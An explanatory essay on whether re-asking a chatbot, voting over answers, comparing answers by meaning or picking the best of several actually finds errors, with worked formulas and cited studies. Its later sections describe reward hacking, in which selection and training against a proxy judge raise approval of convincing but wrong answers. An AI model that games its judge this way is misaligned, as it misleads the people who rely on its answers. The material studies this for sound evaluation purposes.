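Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how many questions voting makes a model less accurate on. The study used the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, which are graduate-level multiple-choice problems in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Bahuguna drew at least 64 answers to every question from two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the accuracy of a vote of 64 with that of one answer. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, Bahuguna formed the hypotheses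 on 47 of the questions and fixed the thresholds before analysing the other 151. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of those 151 for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

These figures sound worse than they are, because average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A question counts as hurt however small the drop, and accuracy can't drop far on a question the model rarely gets right. Suppose the right answer to one question has a 20% probability and a wrong answer has 50%. With enough votes, the chance of being right falls to almost zero, a loss of about 20 points. On another question, the right answer has 40% and each of the three wrong ones has 20%, so voting can add nearly 60 points. Three questions of the first kind and one of the second would leave the average about the same, even though voting hurt three of the four.

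Someone scoring a whole test would therefore still prefer voting, but only slightly. On the 151 later questions, Qwen's average did not change. Llama's result is less surprising than Qwen's because Llama's accuracy with one answer was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

The two models are small and old by current standards, and Bahuguna could not extend the test to reasoning models. One of the three candidates was unavailable from the hosting service, and the other two often hit their output limit before reaching an answer. Althoubi was able to test the effect of reasoning with Qwen3 models, which can answer with it on or off. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of eight answers were right, because voting can most easily lower accuracy on these. On GPQA-Diamond, they made up 47.0% of questions for the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning and 33.9% with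 it. Averaged over two model sizes and five test sets, the share fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

This measure is slightly different, because a right answer with fewer than half the votes can still win, but it suggests that voting puts far fewer questions at risk with a stronger model. On questions that a model mostly got right, a vote of eight produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. On questions that it mostly got wrong, the vote may have been less likely to find the right answer with reasoning models. It did so for 9.8% of these questions, compared with 14.4% for the other models, but there were too few such questions to be confident of the difference. So I would not apply Bahuguna's percentages to a current chatbot, though the same thing can happen on any question where its most common answer is wrong.

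### Counting by hand

An ordinary user rarely asks for eight answers, let alone 64. Two answers are too few for a vote. With three, voting can raise the chance of getting any one question right by at most 9.6 percentage points if there are two possible answers, and by at most 14.8 points if wrong answers never match. Three answers may also all differ, leaving no winner. If wrong answers never match, this happens about 22% of the time when each answer has a 70% chance of being right, and 65% of the time when that chance is 40%.

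Someone who asks twice, and asks a third time only if the first two answers differ, gets the same result as a vote of three and often asks one fewer time. This works only if the decision to stop depends on whether the answers match. A person who stops at the first answer that sounds right is picking the answer they prefer, so the arithmetic of voting no longer applies.

The user also has to tally the answers, noting each one in case the app replaces it. Even a careful tally doesn't show whether the most common answer to a particular question is right, and neither does the chatbot's average accuracy.

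Many replies have no single final answer. Wang and colleagues limit their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, though they suggest it could extend to open text if there were a good way to tell whether two replies agree. Chen and colleagues leave essays and poems as an open problem. According to Hariri and colleagues, researchers rely on scoring guides, comparisons between pairs of replies, or another model as judge for open-ended tasks, and each of these can change the result.

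A reader can still count one conclusion from each essay, but when several conclusions are counted separately, the majority answers can contradict one another. Suppose a tenant asks three times whether the landlord owes compensation, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. The first reply finds both, so it concludes that the landlord owes money. The second finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract, so both conclude that the landlord owes nothing. Two of the three replies therefore find a valid contract, two find a breach, and two conclude that no compensation is due.

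## What agreement and disagreement between answers reveal

A vote selects an answer, but many people who re-ask already have one and only want to know whether to trust it. For them, re-asking is a test for error, and it can fail in two ways. It misses an error when the chatbot repeats its mistake, and it raises a false alarm when the first answer was right and the second is wrong.

### How much a match should reassure

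Suppose a chatbot answers one question twice, in fresh draws that are each right with probability p. The two answers can match because both are right, which happens with probability p². They can also match because both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)², and happen to give the same wrong answer. The collision index, c, is the probability of that coincidence. The share of matches that are right is therefore

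p² / (p² + (1 − p)²c).

If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.7) and two wrong answers match half the time (c = 0.5), both answers are right 49% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 4.5% of the time. The answers therefore match 53.5% of the time, and about 92% of those matches are right.

| Chance that one answer is right (p) | Matches that are right, c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.77 |
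|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 27% | 19% |

Matching answers are least reliable on the questions where the user most needs help. If the chatbot usually gets a question wrong, it may well have made the same mistake twice. Matching answers are almost always right on questions it usually gets right, but the user had little to worry about there.

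In the last case in the table, a match lowers the chance that the answer is right, from 30% for a single answer to 19% for a matching pair. This happens because a second draw matches a right first answer with probability p, which is 30% here, but repeats a wrong one with probability (1 − p)c, which is about 54%. A match makes the answer more likely to be right only if p is larger than (1 − p)c. That requires p to be above about 0.44 when c = 0.77, but only above about 0.09 when c = 0.1.

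More matches don't fix this. Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and a different wrong answer 10% of the time, which makes c about 0.76. When two answers match, they are right about 20% of the time, and when five match, they are right only 3% of the time. A long run of matching answers shows which answer the model is most likely to give, and in this case that answer is wrong.

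Users don't know p, the chance that an answer is right, but a match is some evidence that p is high, because easy questions produce more matches than hard ones. If p is 0.9 for half of someone's questions and 0.3 for the other half, and c, the chance that two wrong answers match, is 0.77 for both, then a single answer is right 60% of the time and a matching pair 70% of the time. A match is therefore mildly encouraging on average, but 98% of the wrong matches come from the hard half.

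### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

A match between two answers is weaker evidence that they are correct if the model's wrong answers often coincide. Althoubi measured this by sampling eight answers to a question and calculating c, the share of pairs of wrong answers that were identical. If five answers are wrong, and three of them are 12 while the others are 15 and 20, three of the ten pairs match, so c is 0.3.

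The study collected 74,944 answers from eight models. The most informative comparisons again come from the two Qwen3 models, because switching their reasoning on or off changes nothing else about them. For the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Test | Type of answer | c, reasoning off | c, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| AIME (competition maths) | Open | 0.141 | 0.263 |
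| AMC (competition maths) | Open | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | Ten options | 0.601 | 0.748 |

The larger model showed the same pattern, so wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice tests, the options were the same either way, but with reasoning on, the wrong answers were concentrated on fewer of them. If wrong answers on GPQA had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, c would have been only 0.33.

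Reasoning may remove the easy mistakes and leave harder questions on which any model might give the same wrong answer. That alone could raise c, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and c was still higher with reasoning in the other nine. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, and the comparisons cover only two sizes of one model family, so the conclusion depends on the differences all being in the same direction.

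Reasoning also makes errors rarer, which makes a match more likely to be right. On GPQA, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 62.9% with reasoning. Using these averages and assuming every question is equally hard, the formula gives a rise in the share of matches that are right from about 62% to 79%, even though c is higher. Overall, a match from a reasoning model is probably stronger evidence that the answer is right. But on the questions the model still gets wrong, a second draw is less likely to expose the mistake than it was without reasoning.

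Agreement remains a useful signal of whether an answer is right, with or without reasoning. Researchers often measure such signals by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. On MATH-500, agreement scored 0.952 for the smaller model without reasoning and 0.918 with it. On the other four tests together, it scored 0.869 without reasoning and 0.805 with it.

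Multiple-choice tests limit how high this score can go, because comparing answers can't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, got 38.6% of the GPQA questions right. If it could answer about 18% of them and picked at random on the rest, more than half of its right answers were luck. Agreement scored 0.605, and Althoubi calculates that, under that assumption, no signal taken from the model's own output could have scored above about 0.74.

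### How often agreed answers are wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. For an assignment, 53 students on a graduate computer science course had collected 50 answers to each question they were given from the GPQA and AIME tests. For each set of 50, Ding compared the share that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59, depending on the model, the test and the type of prompt. A value of 0 would mean no relationship between agreement and correctness, and 1 is the strongest possible relationship.

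GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with itself most often, but selecting answers by agreement raised its accuracy the least. On GPQA, at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of the sets. The most common answer was right in 52% of those sets, compared with about 48% of all sets. When students told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, at least 80% of its answers matched in 59% of the sets, and the most common answer was right in 72% of those.

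The data came from a class in which students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model had answered. Ding reran part of the comparison in May 2026 with the versions recorded, using 48 GPQA questions and 20 answers to each. GPT-4.1's average agreement was again higher than the mini model's (89% against 82%), and both were right on 48% of the questions. This makes it less likely that a difference in versions explains the earlier result, though the sample was too small to confirm that agreement is a worse guide for the larger model.

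GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model, so its 48% error rate can't be applied to current chatbots. Ding asked three newer Claude models the same 48 questions, ten times each. When at least 80% of a model's answers to a question agreed, Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Opus 4.7 36% and Sonnet 4.6 20%. These figures are rough because the test was small, and a few of the GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate the error rates.

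GPQA is also deliberately hard. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on legal documents, a more ordinary task. When a model gave the same answer twelve times, that answer was right in 66 of 77 cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 64 of 72 for a model called Terra and 70 of 76 for Claude Sonnet. Even here, between 8% and 14% of each model's unanimous answers were wrong.

Checking only the answers that vary can miss most of the errors, even when those answers are more likely to be wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several altered versions of financial questions and measured how consistent the answers were. The models were wrong about 34% of the time when their answers varied and 6% of the time when they were consistent. Yet 60% of the wrong answers were in the consistent group, because it contained nine-tenths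 of all answers.

Asking a friend to try the same chatbot may not help either. For 28% of the GPQA questions in the main data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. Ding puts a question in this category when at least 80% of the answers agree and no more than 30% are right. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop asking. In a simulation, a rule that stopped once enough answers agreed needed 60% fewer answers than always collecting 50, with the same error rate.

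### Errors that survive every repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the errors that re-asking cannot reveal. They sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong at temperature zero. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between draws, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall, but repeats a larger share of them every time it is asked. The models date from 2024. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, so some of the self-consistent errors might have varied at a higher setting.

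Tan and colleagues then tried to detect both kinds of error by measuring how much ten answers differed in meaning. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores are partly due to the definition, since measuring disagreement can't detect errors that were selected because the answers agreed. Scores below 0.5 are more surprising, and arise because right answers occasionally vary, which made these errors look more dependable than a typical right answer.

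A detector trained on the model's internal activity did better on self-consistent errors, scoring between 0.69 and 0.86, but chat users can't access that activity. Asking another model may help them more. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of those cases.

Dozens of draws may give the same wrong answer because something links them, or simply because the model often gives that answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of this agreement would be expected if the draws were independent. They selected the sets of 50 draws in Ding's data in which the most common answer was wrong. For each set, they used the other sets on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws at those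 rates, kept the simulated sets in which the most common answer was also wrong, and compared the agreement in the real and simulated sets.

In GPT-4.1's wrong sets on GPQA, about 87% of the answers agreed. The simulation, which drew each answer independently, produced about 79% agreement. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, agreement would have been below 40%. Most of the agreement therefore came from a stable preference for one particular wrong answer. Across the GPT-4.1 family, simulated agreement was 81–93% of the real level on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME.

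The unexplained agreement on AIME may have arisen because each student in the class used a different prompt. The favoured wrong answer could then change from one student's set of answers to the next, and estimates based on other students' sets would miss this. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between sets, the simulation produced more agreement than the real data showed. They also collected new answers from five open models using the same prompt every time, and the simple simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests. But the open models differed from GPT-4.1 in other ways too, so this result doesn't establish that the different prompts were the cause.

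The simulation doesn't explain where the preferences for wrong answers come from. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions common in the training data, or biases from later training, and leave testing both to future experiments.

### Comparing answers by meaning

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because answers that conflict can't all be right. It is hard to tell a conflict from a change of wording, but researchers have developed formal ways to do it.

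Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, started from the idea that a model will tend to repeat facts it learned well in training, while details it makes up will change from one draw to the next. Their best method worked as follows:

1. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each of 238 subjects, mostly people.
2. It wrote 20 more passages about the same subject at temperature 1.
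3. For every sentence in the first passage, the researchers asked a language model whether each of the 20 new passages supported it.
4. The sentence's score was the share of new passages that did not support it, so a high score was a warning.

Human readers judged only 27% of the original sentences fully accurate. When the researchers used the scores to pick out accurate sentences, about 67% of their picks were accurate, averaged over strict and lenient cut-offs. Sentences well supported by the other passages were therefore more likely to be accurate, but many were still wrong. GPT-3 was much less accurate than current chatbots, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

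Most of the benefit came from the first few new passages. Averaged over a whole passage, the scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.78 using 20 new passages and 0.76 using four. This suggests that people comparing answers by hand may need only a few.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave the comparison a more general form. They drew ten answers to a question and sorted them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The semantic entropy then measures how spread out the groups are. In the simplest version it is

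−Σ s ln s,

where s is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. It is 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, 0.69 if they split five to five, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simply counting worked about as well.

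"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of asking a model what the drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes gave the correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong by one letter. Both answers look equally expert, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. In another example, Llama 2 described a different function each time it was asked what the protein STARD10 does.

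The grouping can also create conflicts that don't matter. Llama 2 gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as 1998 in some answers and 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. The two dates are compatible, although someone who needed the exact day might want them kept apart.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a measure that treated every change of wording as uncertainty. The models in these tests are now old, but later results suggest that comparing answers still works. Althoubi calculated the entropy of eight final answers from each of eight newer models, half of them reasoning models, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.828 to 0.879. The tests were different, so the higher scores don't show that the method has improved.

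Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. In 2024 they argued that confabulations were a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that could in theory also detect other kinds. That may be less true of newer and larger models if the pattern Tan and colleagues found has continued.

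### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Long answers contain many claims, so two of them can differ without conflicting. Two biographies of the same person, for example, may cover different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They then calculated the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

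A chat user can do much the same by hand. The first step is to pick out the claims that matter, such as dates, amounts, names and conclusions, and turn each one into a question. The question should not contain the claim. "When did the treaty come into force?" allows a fresh draw, but "Did the treaty come into force in 1994?" gives the model the answer it is supposed to produce independently. The user then asks in new chats, with memory off if possible, and compares the answers by meaning. For an invented treaty, the results might look like this:

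| Claim in the first answer | Three new answers | How to read them |
|---|---|---|
| It came into force in 1994 | 1995, 1994, 1995 | At least one date is wrong, so look it up |
| The parties signed it in Geneva | Geneva, Geneva, Geneva | The model favours Geneva, but this is not confirmation |
| It has 43 members | 43, "just over 40", 43 | The answers are compatible |
| Members can leave with six months' notice | Twelve months, twelve months, twelve months | The first answer was unusual, so check the treaty itself |

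Claims that vary between answers are worth checking first, even when most of the answers agree. In the last row, twelve months appears in three of the four answers, but those three could still be wrong.

It also matters whether the other answers contradict a claim or merely leave it out. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) used a version of semantic entropy that compares each claim with 25 new answers and records whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy of those three categories, so it measures only how mixed the results are. If all 25 answers contradicted the claim, the entropy would be zero, the same as if they all supported it. SelfCheckGPT's score avoids this problem by counting the passages that fail to support a sentence. But it also penalises a true detail that the other passages omit, so asking a direct question about each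 claim is more informative than regenerating the whole answer.

Asking a chatbot the same question three more times will expose some errors and miss others. If it gives the same wrong date 60% of the time, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the three new answers will differ. If it gives that date 95% of the time, the chance is 14%. Re-asking can also cast doubt on correct answers. When a chatbot gets a fact right 90% of the time, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three new answers will be wrong. In a report with twenty such facts, all correct the first time, the user could expect to doubt five or six.

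That can still be a good use of a few minutes, since a short list of doubtful claims is quicker to look up than a whole report. But the stable claims remain unchecked, and any that would cause serious problems if wrong need to be checked against a source. When Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-3's passages with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of 20 more passages by GPT-3, the correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

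## Choosing the best of several answers

People who regenerate an answer usually read the versions and keep the one they like best, rather than counting votes. The formal version is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one that a judge rates highest. The judge may be a person, another model or a set of software tests. Best-of-n can find a right answer that appears only once in ten draws, which a vote would usually discard. It can also lose a right answer that appears nine times in ten if the judge rates the one wrong answer higher.

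### Two answers and one choice

When someone takes two fresh draws, each right with probability p, the judge makes a difference only if one answer is right and the other wrong. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Picking skill, d, is the probability that the judge then picks the right one. Both answers are right with probability p², so the accuracy of the chosen answer is

p² + 2p(1 − p)d.

The gain over a single answer is p(1 − p)(2d − 1). It is positive if the judge does better than a coin toss (d above one half) and negative if it does worse.

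The same reasoning extends to a person who compares each new answer with their current favourite and keeps the winner. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.7), the favourite is right this often:

| Picking skill (d) | 2 answers | 3 answers | 4 answers | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 65.8% | 63.5% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 74.2% | 76.1% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
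| 0.9 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 91% | 97.3% | 99.2% | towards 100% |

As the number of answers grows, the odds that the judge's favourite is right approach d/(1 − d) times the odds for a single answer, where d is the judge's picking skill. For a skill of 0.6, that multiplier is only 1.5, so a mediocre judge gets most of the possible benefit from the first few answers.

The table assumes that every comparison is an independent judgement with the same chance of error, but real judges tend to repeat their errors. A reader who is misled by a confident tone once will probably be misled by it again, so a wrong answer that sounds confident could keep winning through many comparisons.

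The gain also depends on p. It is largest when p is 0.5, where a perfect judge adds 25 percentage points, and it is at most 4.75 points when p is 0.95 or 0.05. The judge's skill therefore matters most on questions that the chatbot sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

### When the answer can be tested

Picking skill is close to 1 when the user can test an answer. They can run a piece of code, redo a sum or look for a quotation in its source. The main concern is then whether any of the answers is right. Coverage is the probability that at least one of n draws is correct, which is

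1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A chatbot that solves a problem only 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten tries 89% of the time.

Like the voting formula, this formula applies to a single question, not to a chatbot's average accuracy over many questions. If the chatbot always gets a question wrong, drawing more answers does not increase coverage.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed how much coverage can grow. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model from that year, try to fix real bugs reported in software projects, and checked each attempt with the project's own tests. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs at a total cost of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% and cost $39.

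The results were very different when the researchers had to choose an answer without a test. On competition maths problems, at least one of 100 answers from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right for 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of 10,000 was right for 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried picking an answer by voting and by having another model score the answers, but the best method's success rate rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% as the number of answers grew from 100 to 10,000. Some of the right answers may have been lucky, since only the final number had to match, but the methods failed to pick a right answer for more than half of the problems that had one.

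Many tests people can run at home are weaker than a project's full test suite. Suppose two of ten drafts of a program work, and the user tries each draft on one simple example. Both working drafts pass. If each of the eight faulty drafts has a 20% chance of passing, 1.6 of them will pass on average, so only about 56% of the drafts that pass work. With a stricter test that faulty drafts pass 1% of the time, 96% of the drafts that pass work.

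A test can also check the wrong thing. Finding a quotation in its source proves that the chatbot did not invent it, but the passage may not support the chatbot's conclusion. Redoing a sum confirms the arithmetic, though the chatbot may have added up the wrong figures.

### When the judge goes by appearance

Often there is no quick test, and the judge has to go by how an answer looks. AI developers have the same problem on a much larger scale. Many use a reward model, a model that scores answers and has usually learned to do so from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score is only a proxy for what the developers want, such as correctness.

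Choosing the answer with the highest score favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates an item's value, and the highest bidder has probably overestimated it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. They trained proxy reward models to imitate it, then selected answers by their proxy scores. As they selected from more answers, the gold score rose to a maximum and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called reward overoptimization. Larger models wrote better answers but showed about the same amount of overoptimization.

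*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines reward hacking for selection that happens when a trained model is answering questions. It occurs when, past some threshold, stronger selection keeps raising the proxy score but makes the chosen answers worse by the true measure. For best-of-n, the threshold is a number of answers drawn.

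Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as the number of draws grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable", but their theorem also allows steady improvement, so whether quality rises and then falls depends on the judge.

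In one experiment, the proxy score matched the true score except among the highest-scoring answers, which it ranked in reverse. When the reversal affected the top 5% of answers, a more cautious selection method achieved a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n did, from around 50 draws onward.

On real tests of reasoning, accuracy can fall steeply as the number of answers grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and chose among them with an openly available reward model. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. On harder reasoning puzzles, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Penalising answers that were unusual for the reward model prevented most of the fall on the maths problems, where accuracy at 512 draws was 81.1%.

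Other recent work is more favourable to best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is optimal by win rate, a common measure of how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, if the reward model ranks typical pairs of answers well and the number of draws is properly tuned. They still find that reward hacking can occur when the number of draws is large. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, stress the amount of human preference data used to train the reward model, because training on more comparisons makes it more accurate.

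### Good scores, poor choices

A judge can seem accurate in a general test and still be poor at choosing between answers to the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions that people had put to chatbots, and compared these scores with reference scores for quality. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question.

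Some questions tend to get good answers from every model, and others get poor ones. A judge that can tell these questions apart will have a respectable overall correlation, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so about two-thirds of the pairs were tied. Picking the answer with the top score found the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. It achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

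On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 picked the better one 80.6% of the time when it saw both together. When Landesberg instead compared the scores GPT-5 gave each answer separately, the figure was 60.5%, counting a tie as half. If GPT-5 were equally good at picking correct answers, and each of two answers had a 70% chance of being correct, it would pick a correct one about 83% of the time with direct comparison and 74% with separate scores.

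These figures are somewhat inflated, since 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Direct comparison also did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget. Still, a person choosing between two versions should probably read them side by side rather than rely on their memory of one.

Most of the answers in the main test came from differently configured models. Landesberg also ran a trial in which all four answers came from the same model, which is much closer to pressing a regenerate button. The judge picked the best answer 27.4% of the time, barely better than chance, and achieved 2.2% of the possible improvement. These numbers are rough because the trial had only 24 questions, but the choice is probably harder when the answers come from one model, since they tend to be alike.

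### More approval, hardly more correctness

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied judges that see a question and an answer but no answer key. In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judged them. Zhou ran hidden tests on every program.

With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the tests. When the judge chose the best of 16 programs for each problem, its approval rate for the chosen programs rose to 88%, but only 29% passed. The gap between approval and passing therefore grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points. With a larger judge from the same family, the gap was 37.8 points with 16 programs. When another company's model judged its own answers to 30 competition maths problems, the gap was 34.8 points.

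The chosen programs were slightly better than before, but the gap grew because the judge needed to approve only one program out of 16, and it approved a lot of faulty ones. The judge's approval of a single program was a good reason to be impressed by it. With 16 programs to choose from, approval became much easier to get, but it wasn't much better evidence that the chosen program worked.

Training a model against such a judge did more damage. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own answers to school maths questions, rewarding the answers that the model itself judged correct, and limited its reasoning so that it made many mistakes. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other models were also more likely to accept the new wrong answers.

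Zhou reports how often each judge approved right and wrong answers, which gives a rough value for its picking skill. If a judge keeps an approved answer over a rejected one and otherwise picks at random, then

d = ½(1 + share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved).

| Judge | Picking skill before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 66% | 53% |
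| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69% | 58% |

These values combine answers to different questions, so the judges' skill on any one question may be lower, as it was in Landesberg's test. Even so, training the model on one judge's approval brought the performance of all four judges closer to chance, including the three that were not used in the training. The effect was much smaller when the model could reason at length and was right most of the time, because there were fewer wrong answers for the training to make convincing.

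The judge approved far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was given. Qwen3-4B approved 1.2% of the wrong answers under this instruction, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming problems, writing its own solution first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. A person may have the same difficulty, since people often ask a chatbot because they can't work out the answer themselves.

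### How much harm a few draws can do

Most of the evidence for reward hacking comes from machine judges choosing among dozens or hundreds of answers, whereas a chat user might look at two to four. To see what difference this makes, imagine ranking every answer a chatbot might give to a question by how convincing the judge finds it, with u running from 0 for the least convincing to 1 for the most. Let Q(u) be the chance that an answer at rank u is right. The accuracy of the most convincing of n answers is then

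∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

Best-of-n gives each rank u a weight of n uⁿ⁻¹. The average rank of the chosen answer is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one answer, 0.67 for two and 0.8 for four.

Re-asking and keeping a favourite therefore selects for persuasive answers, even with very few draws. Whether it also selects for correct answers depends on the shape of Q. If convincing answers are no more likely to be right than others, accuracy doesn't change, but the most convincing of four answers is, on average, more convincing than 80% of the alternatives. If the chance of being right rises evenly from 60% for the least convincing answers to 80% for the most convincing, the most convincing of four is right 76% of the time, compared with 70% for a single answer. If the chance falls evenly from 80% to 60% instead, the most convincing of four is right 64% of the time.

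Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this formula to work out when best-of-n goes wrong. A judge may be sound on ordinary answers and fail only on unusually impressive ones. With few draws, such answers seldom turn up. The chance that the chosen answer comes from the faulty group is:

| Where the judge fails | 2 draws | 4 draws | 16 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
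| Most convincing 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| Most convincing 5% | 10% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| Most convincing eighth | 23% | 41% | 88% | nearly 100% |

This chance is also an upper limit on how much the fault can change accuracy. With four draws, a fault in the top 1% can therefore lower accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, however badly the judge does there. With 64 draws, the limit is 47 points.

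Whether drawing more answers keeps helping depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. When an answer gets an extremely high score, either it is very good or the judge has greatly overrated it. If large errors are rare enough, as when errors follow a bell curve, the answer is probably good and more draws keep helping. If they are more common, then with enough draws the highest scores are unrelated to quality, and the chosen answer is no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if the judge's errors are largest on bad answers.

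Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers to each question, to see how often this happens. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six failures were all on a set of short programming problems. One model did best with two answers and was 5.9 points less accurate with 32. Three others did best with a single answer, and choosing among 32 lowered their accuracy by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

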